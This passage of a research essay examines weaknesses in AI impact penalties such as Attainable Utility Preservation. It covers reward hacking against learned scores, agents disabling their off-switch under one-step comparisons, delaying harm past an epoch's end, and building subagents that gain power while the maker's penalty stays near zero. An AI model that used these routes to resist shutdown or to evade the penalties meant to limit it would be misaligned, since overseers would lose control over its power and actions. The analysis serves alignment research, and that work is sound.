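They also prove that no monitor can detect such errors from the training record alone, however complete it is, because the verifier gives the same verdicts whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. The same reasoning seems to apply to AUP, where a long log of low penalties would look the same whether the agent's power had stayed level or had grown without the network detecting it.

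The experiment made exploitation easy by planting the hint and starting with a model that had already learned to use it part of the time. In simpler simulations, Moya and colleagues varied how often the learner made accepted errors at the start. Training increased the number of correct answers when errors made up 10% of accepted answers, but correct answers declined throughout when errors made up half. A learner that rarely encounters a blind spot may therefore never come to rely on it, which could explain the SafeLife results. This rarity does not protect an agent that searches through many plans before acting.

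*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the illustration. It generated N answers and kept the one that a learned verifier scored highest. The learned score kept rising with N, but true quality peaked at around N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048. With a verifier that executed the answers, quality rose steadily to 0.83. In the self-improvement loops that Hu and Tang studied, models proposed four new versions of their instructions at a time and kept the best if it beat the current one on a small test. The final score overstated accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

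Larger penalties did little to stop a model from finding loopholes in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). The study rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, without the amendments that had later closed their loopholes, and rewarded a model for good outcomes under the old rules. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery, but the share it eventually found stayed largely flat. This is what one would expect if the penalties for using the loopholes were close to zero, since they would still be small after multiplying. The study also tested several ways of restraining the training itself on three of the regulations. The best of these, making the model's answers less varied, cut the share from 70% to 57%.

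None of these studies tested AUP, and nobody seems to have set a strong optimiser against its learned Q-values. The studies' numerical results don't apply to AUP, because its flawed score is a penalty for changing abilities rather than a reward for correct answers. An error in the penalty matters only if it affects an action that is both harmful and useful for the main goal, and the subtraction removes some errors, as described above. Two general findings still apply: optimising against a fixed score tends to find its errors, and this can't be detected from the score alone.

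### Ensembles, pessimism and further training

One common fix is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, recommends ensembles for estimating how uncertain a learned reward is. In the illustration, averaging four networks with independent errors cuts their standard deviation from 2 to 1. The lowest estimate among 1,000 risky actions is then about 1.8 instead of −1.5, but among a million it is close to zero.

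Real networks also share errors if they train on the same data. If half of the error variance is common to all of them, even an unlimited number of networks only reduces the standard deviation to 1.4. In SafeLife, every network that learned from the down-sampled screens would have lacked the same information. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles of learned reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

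Another approach is to make the estimates pessimistic, so that the agent doesn't benefit from the network's errors on unfamiliar actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a well-known version, conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of actions that are rare in the data. This makes sense for a main reward, because the agent then avoids unfamiliar actions, but with AUP's auxiliary rewards it can make those actions more attractive by reducing their penalty. For example, if a takeover would raise the true Q-value for painting from 5 to 9, but conservative Q-learning lowers the takeover's estimate to 5, the penalty is zero.

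Pessimism for AUP must therefore mean assuming a large change wherever the network is unsure, which works only if the network is unsure in the right places. If the designers add the same margin of 4 to the penalty of every action except the no-op, the widget's penalty becomes 4.5 and the penalty of the best of 1,000 risky actions becomes 4.06, so the agent still prefers the risky action. Overman and Bayati prove that if each score's error is bounded, errors shift the total penalty by at most twice the sum of the bounds, so harmful actions remain preventable if their true penalties are larger than that. That condition fails when a blind spot hides the entire change.

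Too much pessimism also makes the agent useless. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ was high enough. *RLVP* (2026), a study of training with penalties, found that a penalty with no reward for the outcome cut task success to zero in every run. It also warns that if a learned judge checks compliance, the agent will just game the judge instead.

Designers could instead keep training the network as the agent changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, reports that retraining a learned reward on fresh human feedback slows exploitation of that reward, but each round helps less than the one before. Continued training also gives the agent a chance to corrupt the data. Turner and colleagues suggested learning the auxiliary Q-values and the main task at the same time, using experience from one goal to learn about another. This would keep the estimates more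 current, but the agent's actions would still determine what experience they were trained on.

Independent checks look more promising. When Moya and colleagues used the true correctness of a random quarter of accepted answers to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 2.2% without the checks. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 questions never used for selection was enough to remove the average bias from a loop's reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

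An independent check of AUP's learned estimates would put the agent in the state an action leads to and measure how well it can then pursue the auxiliary goal. This is feasible in a game that can be restarted from any position. In a factory, the designers would have to let the robot take over the neighbouring line to find out how much better it could then paint. They could run the check in a simulation instead, but it would miss any source of power the simulation leaves out.

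## Effects that arrive after the comparison ends

Even with exact Q-values, the penalty can miss damage that a plan does later, because it compares two futures at a particular moment. How far ahead the comparison reaches depends on the discount factor, how long the agent stays idle before the comparison and, in the 2018 version, the end of a fixed planning period, and each of these limits excludes different effects.

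### Three limits in time

The discount factor γ gradually reduces the weight of later effects. Suppose an action lowers an auxiliary reward by 1 at every step, starting 50 steps from now. With γ = 0.9, the Q-value falls by only 0.05, compared with 10 if the loss started at once. With γ = 0.996, which Turner and colleagues used in their 2019 gridworlds, it falls by about 205, compared with 250 if the loss started at once.

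If the main and auxiliary rewards are both discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the agent has little reason to postpone a takeover, because delay shrinks the reward and the penalty at the same rate. A takeover 50 steps away keeps about 0.5% of each. If the designers instead use 0.99 for the main reward and 0.9 for the auxiliary rewards, the same takeover keeps about 60% of its reward but only 0.5% of its penalty, which gives the agent a reason to wait.

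The waiting time is the number of steps the calculation keeps the agent idle before measuring what it could achieve. In the 2019 formula it is one step. After that step, the Q-value assumes the agent pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. So if the agent could still bring about or cancel an effect after one idle step, the effect appears on both sides of the subtraction and mostly drops out.

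The factory takeover had a scaled penalty of 0.7 because the robot's Q-values for painting and sorting were both 5 after a no-op, which holds only if the robot loses its chance by waiting. If it can still take over the line one step later, its best plan for either task after a no-op is to do so then. Painting is worth 9 after an immediate takeover and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 after a takeover one step later. For sorting, the values are 8 and 7.2. The scaled penalty is then 1.7 ÷ 15.3, or 0.11. In general it is (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.004 at γ = 0.996. This penalty measures the value lost by waiting one step, not the power the robot gains.

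The third limit is the end of the epoch in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. The agent makes the best plan for the rest of the epoch, counts its main goal only until the epoch ends, and then starts a new epoch with a fresh impact budget. The waiting time is much longer than one step, because the agent idles until the plan is over. If the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down, the penalty for opening the door compares idling for three steps with opening the door and idling for two. After the wait, the calculation measures what the agent could achieve over a further period, the attainable horizon. An effect that begins after this period doesn't count, and the wait gets shorter as the epoch runs out.

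### Why one-step AUP disables its off-switch

Suppose the designers will shut the robot down in five steps unless it disables its off-switch. The only auxiliary reward is survival, which earns 1 for each step the robot is on, and γ is 0.9. If the robot disables the switch now, it stays on forever and its survival value is 10. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so its survival value is also 10 and disabling the switch now incurs no penalty.

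If the comparison happens only at shutdown, the idle robot has collected 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.1 and will never collect more.

| Idle steps before the comparison | Survival value if it disables first | Survival value if it only waits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 4.1 | 5.9 |

These values include the reward collected during the wait. Comparing only the values at the end of the wait gives 10 against 0, and discounting that difference over five steps also gives 5.9. The penalty is zero until the wait is long enough to reach the shutdown, and then it appears all at once.

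Turner and colleagues analyze a version with shutdown after two steps. They put the one-step penalty at 1 instead of 0 because they leave one step's reward out of the idle robot's value. With their γ, comparing with shutdown itself gives a penalty of 250, so the difference between 0 and 1 hardly matters.

The Correction gridworld tests this case. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, but the level shuts it off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch by touching it. It can't reach the goal in two steps, so the best outcome is that it lets the shutdown happen and fails its task. With the one-step version of AUP, the agent disabled the switch unless λ was so high that it would never finish any level. Turner explains in *Attainable Utility Preservation* that after one idle step, the best policy for a typical auxiliary goal is to disable the switch anyway, so disabling it now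 and idling first lead to nearly identical futures.

The version that passed all five gridworlds made its comparison after a longer wait. For example, it compared disabling the switch and then idling for four steps with idling for five. In the experiments the wait ran to the ninth step, and its length did not affect the results as long as it covered the relevant events. This is only partly reassuring, because the level's designers knew that shutdown would come after two steps and the agents had a perfect model of the level with which to simulate the wait. The SafeLife agents had neither a model nor a longer wait, so their low side effects are not evidence about harm that an agent could still have stopped.

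### Harm that happens while the agent is idle

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the same gap with a vase that the agent puts on a conveyor belt. The vase is still whole right after this action, but some steps later it falls off the end and breaks. By then it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the stepwise baseline already includes the damage.

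Suppose the belt drops the vase after five steps, and an auxiliary goal earns 1 for each step the vase is whole. After putting the vase on the belt, the agent could still take it off, so its value for that goal stays at about 10 and the penalty is near zero. The agent then does nothing, which has no penalty by definition, and the vase breaks. If the agent instead makes a widget while the vase falls, it still isn't penalized for the vase, because the vase is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing at that step.

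In another of Krakovna's examples, the agent drops a vase from a tall building. A penalty that compares only present states of the world misses both this case and the previous one. AUP can penalize this one because Q-values depend on future outcomes. If nobody can catch the falling vase, the agent's Q-value for an intact vase decreases as soon as it lets go. One-step AUP misses delayed harm only when the agent could still prevent it and then doesn't.

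Delayed effects are a bigger problem with stronger agents, because they can prevent more of them. If a robot starts a chemical leak that it could plug at any time in the next month, it receives almost no penalty on the first day and none on each day that it leaves the leak alone. A weaker robot that could never plug the leak would face the full penalty at the start.

### Working around the end of an epoch

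Turner's 2018 list of ways to game the penalty includes impact shunting, in which the agent uses some mechanism to delay an impact until the epoch is over, or even until the attainable horizon has passed.

Suppose the epoch and the attainable horizon are 100 steps each. The robot can make extra widgets by draining coolant from the neighbouring line's painting machines, which will seize up permanently 20 steps later unless someone refills them. If it drains the coolant at step 10, the machines no longer work by the end of the epoch and the penalty is large. So the robot also fits a small emergency supply that lasts until step 201. The painting machines now work for the whole period the calculation covers, and the penalty is close to zero.

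Turner relied on intent verification to stop this. The emergency supply makes no widgets, so the test forbids the robot from installing it. But as with the altered morning report, the test allows this if the engineers would react to dead machines by stopping the robot's own work.

The robot may not need a mechanism. If it drains the coolant at step 95, only five idle steps follow before the comparison. The machines are still running then, and an agent that wanted to paint would refill them, so the futures with and without draining look about equally good for painting. Intent verification does not prevent this, because draining the coolant makes widgets and waiting always passes the test. Once the next epoch begins, refilling the coolant would count as a change from the default, so the robot has a reason to let the machines fail.

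As a possible way to remove this incentive to hold back, Turner suggested that designers commit in advance to shutting down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then resumes acting. Shutdown would change how well the agent could achieve every goal, so resuming would bring a large penalty. He was unsure how far to trust this, and it seems easy to get around, since a robot that makes one widget a day is never inactive for long.

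The agent held back in a harmless way in Turner's 2018 experiments. In a level called Beware of Dog, it had to cross a dog's path to reach its goal. The calculation assumes the agent does nothing after each action, so stepping into the path early meant standing there until the dog arrived. The agent therefore waited until near the end of its plan, when little idle time was left. Turner counted this in the method's favour, as a sign that people could switch the agent off halfway through a plan without causing an accident. He also noted that some harmless plans begin with a step that would be harmful if the agent stopped there, so the agent has to find awkward ways to carry them out.

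### Longer waits

The usual fix for the one-step comparison is an inaction rollout. A model of the environment predicts what happens if the agent acts and then idles for many steps, and what happens if it idles throughout. The penalty compares the Q-values at the end of the two predictions. This catches the vase on the belt, the leak, and the disabled off-switch, provided that the damage or shutdown would happen before the rollout ends.

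In February 2020 Turner suggested a one-week wait, with survival as the measured goal, and thought that this would penalise all the classic scenarios in which an AI causes a catastrophe by gaining power. But a fixed wait misses effects that take longer to arrive. If the designers plan to shut the robot down on day 10, it can disable the switch on day 1 or 2 without penalty, because a week later it would still be on whether or not it had disabled the switch. From day 3 the comparison reaches the shutdown, and disabling the switch is heavily penalised. A fixed wait therefore rewards an agent for acting early, unlike an epoch, which rewards it for acting late.

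A shutdown that the agent doesn't expect is less of a problem. In an example from *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a person will shut it off. Disabling the switch in advance has a scaled penalty of 0.002, more than the 0.001 the agent could gain on average. Then it sees the person bring out the switch. Shutdown is now almost certain, and the penalty for disabling the switch rises to about 1.9. The main goal is never worth more than 1, so the agent stays still.

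A more basic limitation is that a longer wait matters only if something happens while the agent is idle. If the neighbouring line will still be there in a week, a robot that has idled for a week can take it over then. At the end of the wait, the two futures again differ by one step's delay, and the scaled penalty is 0.11, as before. Turner's optimism about the week seems to depend on the agent losing its opportunity while idle, most obviously because people switch it off. He later worried that the best a very capable agent could do hardly ever changes unless somebody shuts it off, so he changed the penalty's scale.

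The comparison also needs to cover more than one moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that Turner's rollouts compare the futures at a single step and miss anything that happens afterwards. They propose comparing after every number of idle steps, starting from zero, and adding the results with weights that shrink by a factor of γ each time. For the off-switch, the idle robot has a value of 10 in the first five comparisons and 0 in all later ones, which averages to 4.1. The penalty is again 5.9, and the designers no longer have to guess when to compare. Effects in the far future still count for less, but only at the rate set by the discount factor.

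All rollouts need a model that predicts what happens if the agent stays idle for a long time, and an agent that searches hard will find plans whose delayed effects the model fails to predict. The efficient way of computing the weighted sum also assumes an environment without randomness, so Krakovna and colleagues could not run it on the off-switch level, where they tested only the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. The forum post *(In)action rollouts* argues that rollouts are also weak against a subagent that keeps working while its maker idles.

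Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash. If the comparison comes after a short wait, turning the wheel to avoid the crash counts as a big change, so the agent is penalised for driving safely. If it comes after a long wait, the car crashes in both futures and what the agent did beforehand makes no difference. Turner responds that the problem is the choice of idle behaviour, not the stepwise comparison. Following the road would be a better default than letting go of the wheel, but as Krakovna and colleagues note, such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

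### Two penalties and a very long epoch

A long wait can also miss temporary effects. Suppose the robot borrows the factory's computers for 20 steps, becomes far more capable, and returns them. A comparison at the end of the epoch would show no change. The 2018 version therefore calculates both an immediate penalty, based on abilities right after the action, and a long-term penalty, based on abilities after the wait, and applies the larger one.

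An agent could still hide some impact in the smaller penalty, but only a limited amount. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the designers can cover both penalties by halving the impact budget. Using the larger penalty doesn't help when both are small, as with the coolant drained at step 95. A good painter would refill the machines right after the robot drains them, and the same is true five steps later.

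If the epoch is very long, its end is far off for most of the agent's working life, but the problem remains in the last stretch. A long epoch also makes ordinary work look impactful, because almost any action slightly changes the chance that people will shut the agent down at some point in the next century, and the long-term penalty counts these small changes. Turner listed this noise among the method's open problems.

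An endless epoch does not work either. If the agent is sure to be off by the end of the wait, it can achieve nothing by then whether or not it acts, so even the reference action, making one paperclip, has a long-term penalty of zero. A safeguard then gives every action except the no-op a penalty of 1.01, and the agent never does anything. Turner expected the same inaction in the real world if the epoch's length went to infinity. He thought that moving the end of the epoch forward, so that the agent always plans 100 years ahead, would create another problem, because the agent would judge its plans by a different period each day and might abandon today what it planned yesterday.

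Turner left a related question open about the attainable horizon. Suppose the best painter uses 2 litres of paint per step and the horizon is 100 steps, so painting needs 200 litres. If the factory holds 1,000 litres, the robot can use 800 for its own purposes without changing its value for painting. Turner thought the reference action might cover this case. Making a paperclip would presumably not change the measured abilities either, so the safeguard would freeze the agent, which is safe but leaves the robot idle.

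### Effects that the agent should undo

Rollouts penalize the agent for delayed harm in advance, which removes its reason to prevent the harm later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show this in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* with an agent that must leave a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, and the agent receives the penalty for the vase then. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

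AUP makes this worse because it penalises increases as well as decreases in attainable utility. Suppose the trip is worth 1 and the change to the vase carries a penalty of 0.3 at λ = 1. An agent that leaves the door open scores 0.7. An agent that closes it scores 0.4, because it is penalised 0.3 for opening the door and another 0.3 for saving a vase that was about to break. Krakovna told AXRP that examples like this one had changed her mind about the stepwise baseline, which her 2018 paper had favoured. She compared the door to a power plant whose builder should clean up the pollution it causes.

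Krakovna and colleagues recommend the initial inaction baseline instead. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have stayed whole, so the agent is penalized when the vase breaks, however long that takes, and can avoid the penalty by closing the door. A disabled off-switch also produces a difference from the baseline as soon as the shutdown date has passed. Turner had objected to this baseline in 2018 because the actual world drifts ever further from the one in which the agent did nothing, so the agent would try to preserve opportunities from an outdated course of events.

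The initial baseline also brings back the problem of the robot that rescues a vase from the conveyor belt and then puts it back. Krakovna and colleagues would prevent this through the main reward, by rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is whole and not just once for the rescue. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) objects that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects. Daniel Filan raised another difficulty on AXRP, which is that if an agent finds a cure for cancer, the designers would have to write down all the good consequences it should not undo.

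A limited window is a possible compromise. *Low impact agency* (2023) treats a window of τ steps as an initial inaction baseline that starts now. The agent may undo its own effects within the window, which can be good or bad, and effects that arrive after the window aren't counted. Undoing effects has some merit, according to the paper, since a robot should close the door behind it, but reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm once other people have made plans around it. Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task, but called the idea a bit hacky and said the right choice of baseline was still an open question.

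## Acting through other agents

Each Q-value in the penalty measures what one particular agent could achieve. If the factory robot builds a second machine that it cannot control, the penalty counts that machine's abilities only where they change what the robot itself could do. The 2018 discussion of AUP already included a helper that pursued the agent's real goal but would switch to another goal on request. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) generalizes this example, arguing that an agent able to build and program a subagent can often keep its own penalty at or near zero while the subagent grows powerful.

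### A subagent that steps aside

Suppose the robot can build the subagent in a single action, written "build" below, and gives it two rules before switching it on:

1. If your maker starts pursuing an auxiliary goal on the next step, dismantle yourself and leave everything as it was.
2. Otherwise, pursue the main reward.

The recipe relies on two assumptions. The subagent must be able to tell whether its maker is pursuing an auxiliary goal, and when the subagent acts freely, it must not advance any auxiliary goal further than its maker could have alone. A subagent that makes widgets and never paints easily meets the second assumption for painting.

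Let s′ be the state that follows if the agent does nothing in s, and let Vᵢ(s′) be the value of the best plan for auxiliary goal i from there. The reward r during the step itself is the same whether the agent builds or waits. For the no-op, the definition of a Q-value gives:

Q(s, ∅) = r + γ × Vᵢ(s′)

After building, the maker has two kinds of plan for goal i:

- It pursues goal i at once. The subagent dismantles itself, the world is back in s′, and the plan is worth Vᵢ(s′).
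- It does something else. The subagent runs free, and by the second assumption the plan is worth at most Vᵢ(s′).

The better of the two is worth Vᵢ(s′), so:

Q(s, build) = r + γ × Vᵢ(s′) = Q(s, ∅)

The same holds for every auxiliary goal, so the penalty for building the subagent is zero. In the factory, the robot's Q-value for painting after a no-op is 5. Once the subagent exists, the robot can either start painting, which removes the subagent and is worth 5, or watch the subagent take over the neighbouring line, which produces no paintwork and is worth 0. The Q-value is the larger of the two, 5, the same as after a no-op. The robot then chooses to watch.

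From then on the maker does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline its penalty at each step is |Q(s, ∅) − Q(s, ∅)|, which is zero whatever the subagent has done to the Q-values. The two rules therefore have to hold only for the subagent's first step. Afterwards the subagent only has to leave its maker able to do nothing, which is a weak restriction. Armstrong points out in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, also from February 2020, that this strategy defeats every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline without longer waits, including his own twenty billion questions.

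The subagent can restore its maker's Q-value to its old level without dismantling itself, by helping or hindering its maker by the right amount. If building the subagent used up paint and lowered the robot's painting value from 5 to 4.6, the subagent could promise help worth 0.4. Since it can observe which goal its maker has taken up, it only has to offset the change for that goal, not all of them at once.

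One commenter objected that the definition is circular, because the subagent's behaviour depends on which action is best for painting, which in turn depends on the subagent's behaviour. Armstrong replied that the maker can avoid this by agreeing on a simple signal with the subagent. If the subagent is built to get out of the way whenever its maker starts moving, it doesn't have to work out what the optimal painter would do.

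### A gridworld with two buttons

Armstrong's main example is a small gridworld that he worked through by hand. The main reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. The maker starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward is γ⁸, where γ is the discount factor. Armstrong doesn't specify a value for γ, but at γ = 0.95 this utility is about 0.66.

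This setup uses the initial inaction baseline and penalises only gains. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so the baseline stays at 0.66, and the maker incurs no penalty while it stays at least eight moves from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one. One move from the red button, the maker's attainable utility would be 0.95, a gain of 0.29. If the penalty weight is high, the maker instead takes a winding corridor, which needs 28 turns.

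A subagent can walk down the short corridor in 9 turns. When it is one move from the red button, its maker is still at base, eight moves behind it, and the penalty is still zero.

| Plan | Turns until the blue button | Main reward at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker takes the winding corridor | 28 | 0.24 |
| Subagent that takes 5 turns to build | 14 | 0.49 |
| Subagent that takes 10 turns to build | 19 | 0.38 |
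| Subagent that takes 18 turns to build | 27 | 0.25 |
| Subagent that takes 19 turns to build | 28 | 0.24 |

Building the subagent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 turns. The advantage can be larger than the table suggests if there is no one-way door just before the blue button. The door stops the maker from turning back towards the red button, so the end of the winding corridor carries no penalty. Without the door, the last stretch lies within eight moves of the red button, so the maker is penalized on the way, while a maker that sends a subagent stays at base and avoids those penalties. The subagent can then be the best plan even if building it carries some penalty.

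The subagent is still partly constrained under this baseline. If it headed for the red button, the maker's best plan for that goal would be to stand still and let the subagent press it, and the maker's attainable utility would rise from 0.66 to 1 as the subagent approached. The subagent must therefore avoid pressing the red button, and if the button lay across the short corridor, it would have to take the longer route. The constraint now prohibits pressing the button rather than becoming able to press it.

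The example that opened the series, published as the *Appendix*, shows more clearly how much that matters. The robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, and any robot that steps on a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on. The auxiliary reward gives the maker a reason to keep its distance from the glowing squares, so it zigzags down a very long corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest one. If the maker builds a subagent, the subagent can walk onto a glowing square, gain the power the designers were worried about, and teleport to the blue button. The maker's penalty doesn't increase as a result, provided the subagent never presses the red button.

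### Results by baseline and type of penalty

Inaction rollouts change the result for the stepwise baseline. The rollout predicts what happens while the maker idles, and the maker is in fact idling, so the subagent cannot behave well in the prediction and differently in reality. Armstrong concludes that the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts works like an initial inaction baseline that starts when the subagent is created. This protection depends on using the same default for the comparison and the rollout. If the designers compare with idling but roll out another routine, such as ordinary factory work, the maker can program the subagent to protect the maker's abilities only while the maker follows that routine, and then stand idle.

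| What the penalty counts | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Subagent escapes | Subagent mostly escapes: it may become able to achieve the auxiliary goals but not achieve them |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | Subagent escapes | Penalty holds for maker and subagent together |
| Gains and losses | Subagent escapes | Limit on losses holds, limit on gains mostly fails |
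| Changes in chosen facts about the world | Subagent escapes | Penalty holds |

A penalty on losses still works when an agent makes a subagent, because the best the pair could do together is never lower than the best the maker could do given the subagent's program. The pair could always choose to follow that program. Suppose the baseline for the painting goal is 5. If the pair could manage only 3 when both set out to paint, the maker can manage at most 3, so the penalty counts a loss of at least 2 whatever the subagent's program is. A penalty on gains can miss a real gain, because the maker's figure may be 5 while the pair's is 9. The penalty then counts a gain of 0 when the real gain is 4. The only limit left is on the painting that actually gets done, which can't exceed the maker's own figure.

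Armstrong illustrates the limit on losses with a maker that has to give its own legs to the subagent. In this version the red button is 15 moves away, so the maker's attainable utility is 0.46 at γ = 0.95, and without legs it would fall to zero. An independent subagent can't prevent this loss. If it stays away from the red button, the maker can no longer get the reward, and if it presses the button, the reward is used up and nothing is left to attain afterwards. The only solution is a subagent that would go to the red button if its maker ordered it to. The maker never gives the order, and the subagent walks straight to the blue button.

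When the penalty counts both gains and losses, as AUP's does, the subagent must avoid causing either. With a baseline of eight moves, it has to be ready to press the red button on request but take exactly eight turns to get there. Armstrong compares this to someone who has to keep a constant amount of cash within reach, and does so by spending the notes and keeping a bank card. In his limiting case, the maker is boxed inside its subagent. The subagent has promised to obey certain orders that the maker will never give, and it can become very powerful in the meantime.

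Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates how quickly the agent could bring about each possible state of the world. It penalises the agent only for states that have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline. Breaking a vase makes every state with a whole vase unreachable. Building a subagent doesn't hide this loss, at least under the initial inaction baseline, because the agent and subagent together still can't restore the vase. Armstrong judges that subagents "undermine the spirit" of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit power, whereas relative reachability was meant to keep states reachable.

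Building a subagent also undermines relative reachability less, because that measure never limited gains in power. It preserves the ability of the agent and its subagent to reach states, but not necessarily people's ability to reach them. A subagent that ran the whole factory and could restore every machine on the agent's order would incur no penalty, even though the owners could restore nothing.

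### Building the subagent without a penalty

Armstrong says the construction step is the part of his argument most open to criticism. The recipe assumes that building the machine takes one action. A real machine would take many, and while it is half finished the robot could still program it to paint instead. That option might raise the painting value and bring a penalty.

His answer is to build the subagent in a particular order. The maker first chooses the program and hardwires it so that it is difficult to change, and only then adds the part that lets the subagent act. In the gridworld, the maker assembles the body without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns, and attaches the legs last. During those two turns the maker could still walk to the red button unhindered, so its best plan for that goal is the same at every stage and AUP penalises none of them.

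A commenter on Turner's 2018 post described another trick, for long projects. In the example, an agent needs 100 steps to seize control. Before starting, it sets up a device that will delay it by one step unless it pauses at some point. Pausing takes one step but avoids the one-step delay, so at every stage, carrying on and doing nothing leave the agent equally far from control. If the best way to pursue every auxiliary goal is to seize control first, the two options have the same Q-values. The agent never pauses and accepts the one-step delay. Setting up the device changes the Q-values slightly because it makes the whole plan one step longer, but with γ = 0.996 the change is about 0.4%.

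The raw materials needed to build a subagent are a harder problem. A reader of Armstrong's first post noted that if a robot can build subagents, its ability to paint will come largely from its ability to build a painting machine. A capable general-purpose subagent probably takes more parts than a painting machine, so building it could sharply reduce the robot's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal and bring a large penalty. Armstrong's recipe handles this only if the subagent can return the parts or make up for them with its own labour. That seems plausible for a strong subagent, which could paint better than the machine it displaced, but a weak one may be unable to do either.

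In 2018, Turner expected AUP to handle subagents without special treatment, because creating a powerful successor is about as impactful as being one. This is right for a successor that takes orders, since its abilities are effectively its maker's, but Armstrong's examples show that it can fail for one that doesn't. Turner granted this in 2020 and called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the main problem left in impact measurement. He also observed that the examples implicitly give the maker more actions than a gridworld robot normally has, since it can issue requests and install arbitrary programs. Armstrong answered that the ability to manipulate nearby objects already covers this. Turner's point is fair for his own gridworlds, but an agent in a factory or on a computer network would have such actions.

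Turner also noted that the argument assumes that building the subagent is worthwhile for the agent. Armstrong answered that it only has to be worthwhile in terms of the main reward minus the penalty. Because the penalty restricts the agent, spending a few turns on removing it should usually be worthwhile. The penalty for building the subagent doesn't have to be zero, only smaller than the penalty for other useful work. Armstrong suspects that a strong agent would often find that building the subagent carries the smallest penalty of any option, because most actions change many Q-values at once and only something intelligent could hold them all steady.

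Intent verification may offer some protection. Adding "dismantle yourself if I start to paint" to the subagent's program makes no extra widgets, and neither does adding a two-turn wait, so the test should forbid each addition if it is a separate action. If the maker installs the whole program in one action, the subagent passes the test, as Armstrong's observation-controlling helper did, and probably only Turner's stricter rule would stop it.

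The premise looks strongest for software, where starting a copy can be a single action, and weakest for physical robots, which take parts and time to build. A commenter in 2018 asked how AUP would handle an agent that makes copies of itself, perhaps without an off-switch. If two agents achieve the auxiliary goal no better than one, the copy does not even need an instruction to step aside.

### Counting the subagent's abilities

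The obvious fix is to add the subagent's attainable utility to the penalty. In the gridworld, a subagent one move from the red button could press it next turn, so its own value is 0.95, and counting that value would reveal the plan immediately.

Armstrong objects that someone would first have to define what counts as a subagent and what it "could" do. He replaces the subagent with a boulder rolling past the red button. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south makes no sense, because its momentum fixes its path. But a hard-wired program fixes a subagent's path just as firmly. A definition that covers every dangerous machine but excludes boulders would have to say which parts of a physical process are open to choice, and he doubts that anyone can write one.

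The problem does not arise as long as the maker can give the subagent orders. If the subagent would obey when the maker shouted "go south", the maker's own attainable utility for the red button would be 0.95, and the penalty would count it. A penalty on gains is therefore larger for building machines the agent controls than for building machines nobody controls, which gives the agent an incentive to build the more dangerous kind.

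Krakovna disputed the claim that designers need to define a subagent. In her comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, she argued that the agent escaped the penalty in the teleporter example because of the choice of auxiliary reward, which counted only the maker's presses of the red button, and the subagent never pressed it anyway. Designers could instead choose goals that any subagent would achieve by existing. Her example is a reward for reaching any state except the starting state, before the subagent was built, so designers would have to identify only that state. With idle rollouts, the world stays in the starting state unless a subagent has been built, so building one incurs a penalty.

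Armstrong accepted that the rollouts bring back a restriction, but held that it restricts only what the subagent does, so in the teleporter world the subagent could still acquire teleportation. This overlooks that, under Krakovna's reward, a subagent that goes anywhere at all changes the state. His stronger point was that the penalty for building a subagent has to exceed the penalty for safe, useful work, and Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters. Her reward also gives the same signal for a harmless subagent, a moved box or a widget, so it can't distinguish them. It works only if the world doesn't change when the agent does nothing, but in a factory with people in it, the state changes every second whether or not anyone builds anything.

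Another commenter on Armstrong's post proposed to stop comparing with the no-op, so that a subagent's help could no longer be hidden in the baseline. He acknowledged that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. To show how hard it is to assign responsibility, he gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on Carl's age, among many other things, and he concluded that a robust measure would need to encode much of that detail. Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments and that responsibility is "a red herring in impact measurement". His evidence concerned side effects in games without subagents, so it doesn't bear on the commenter's worry.

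### When the other agents are people

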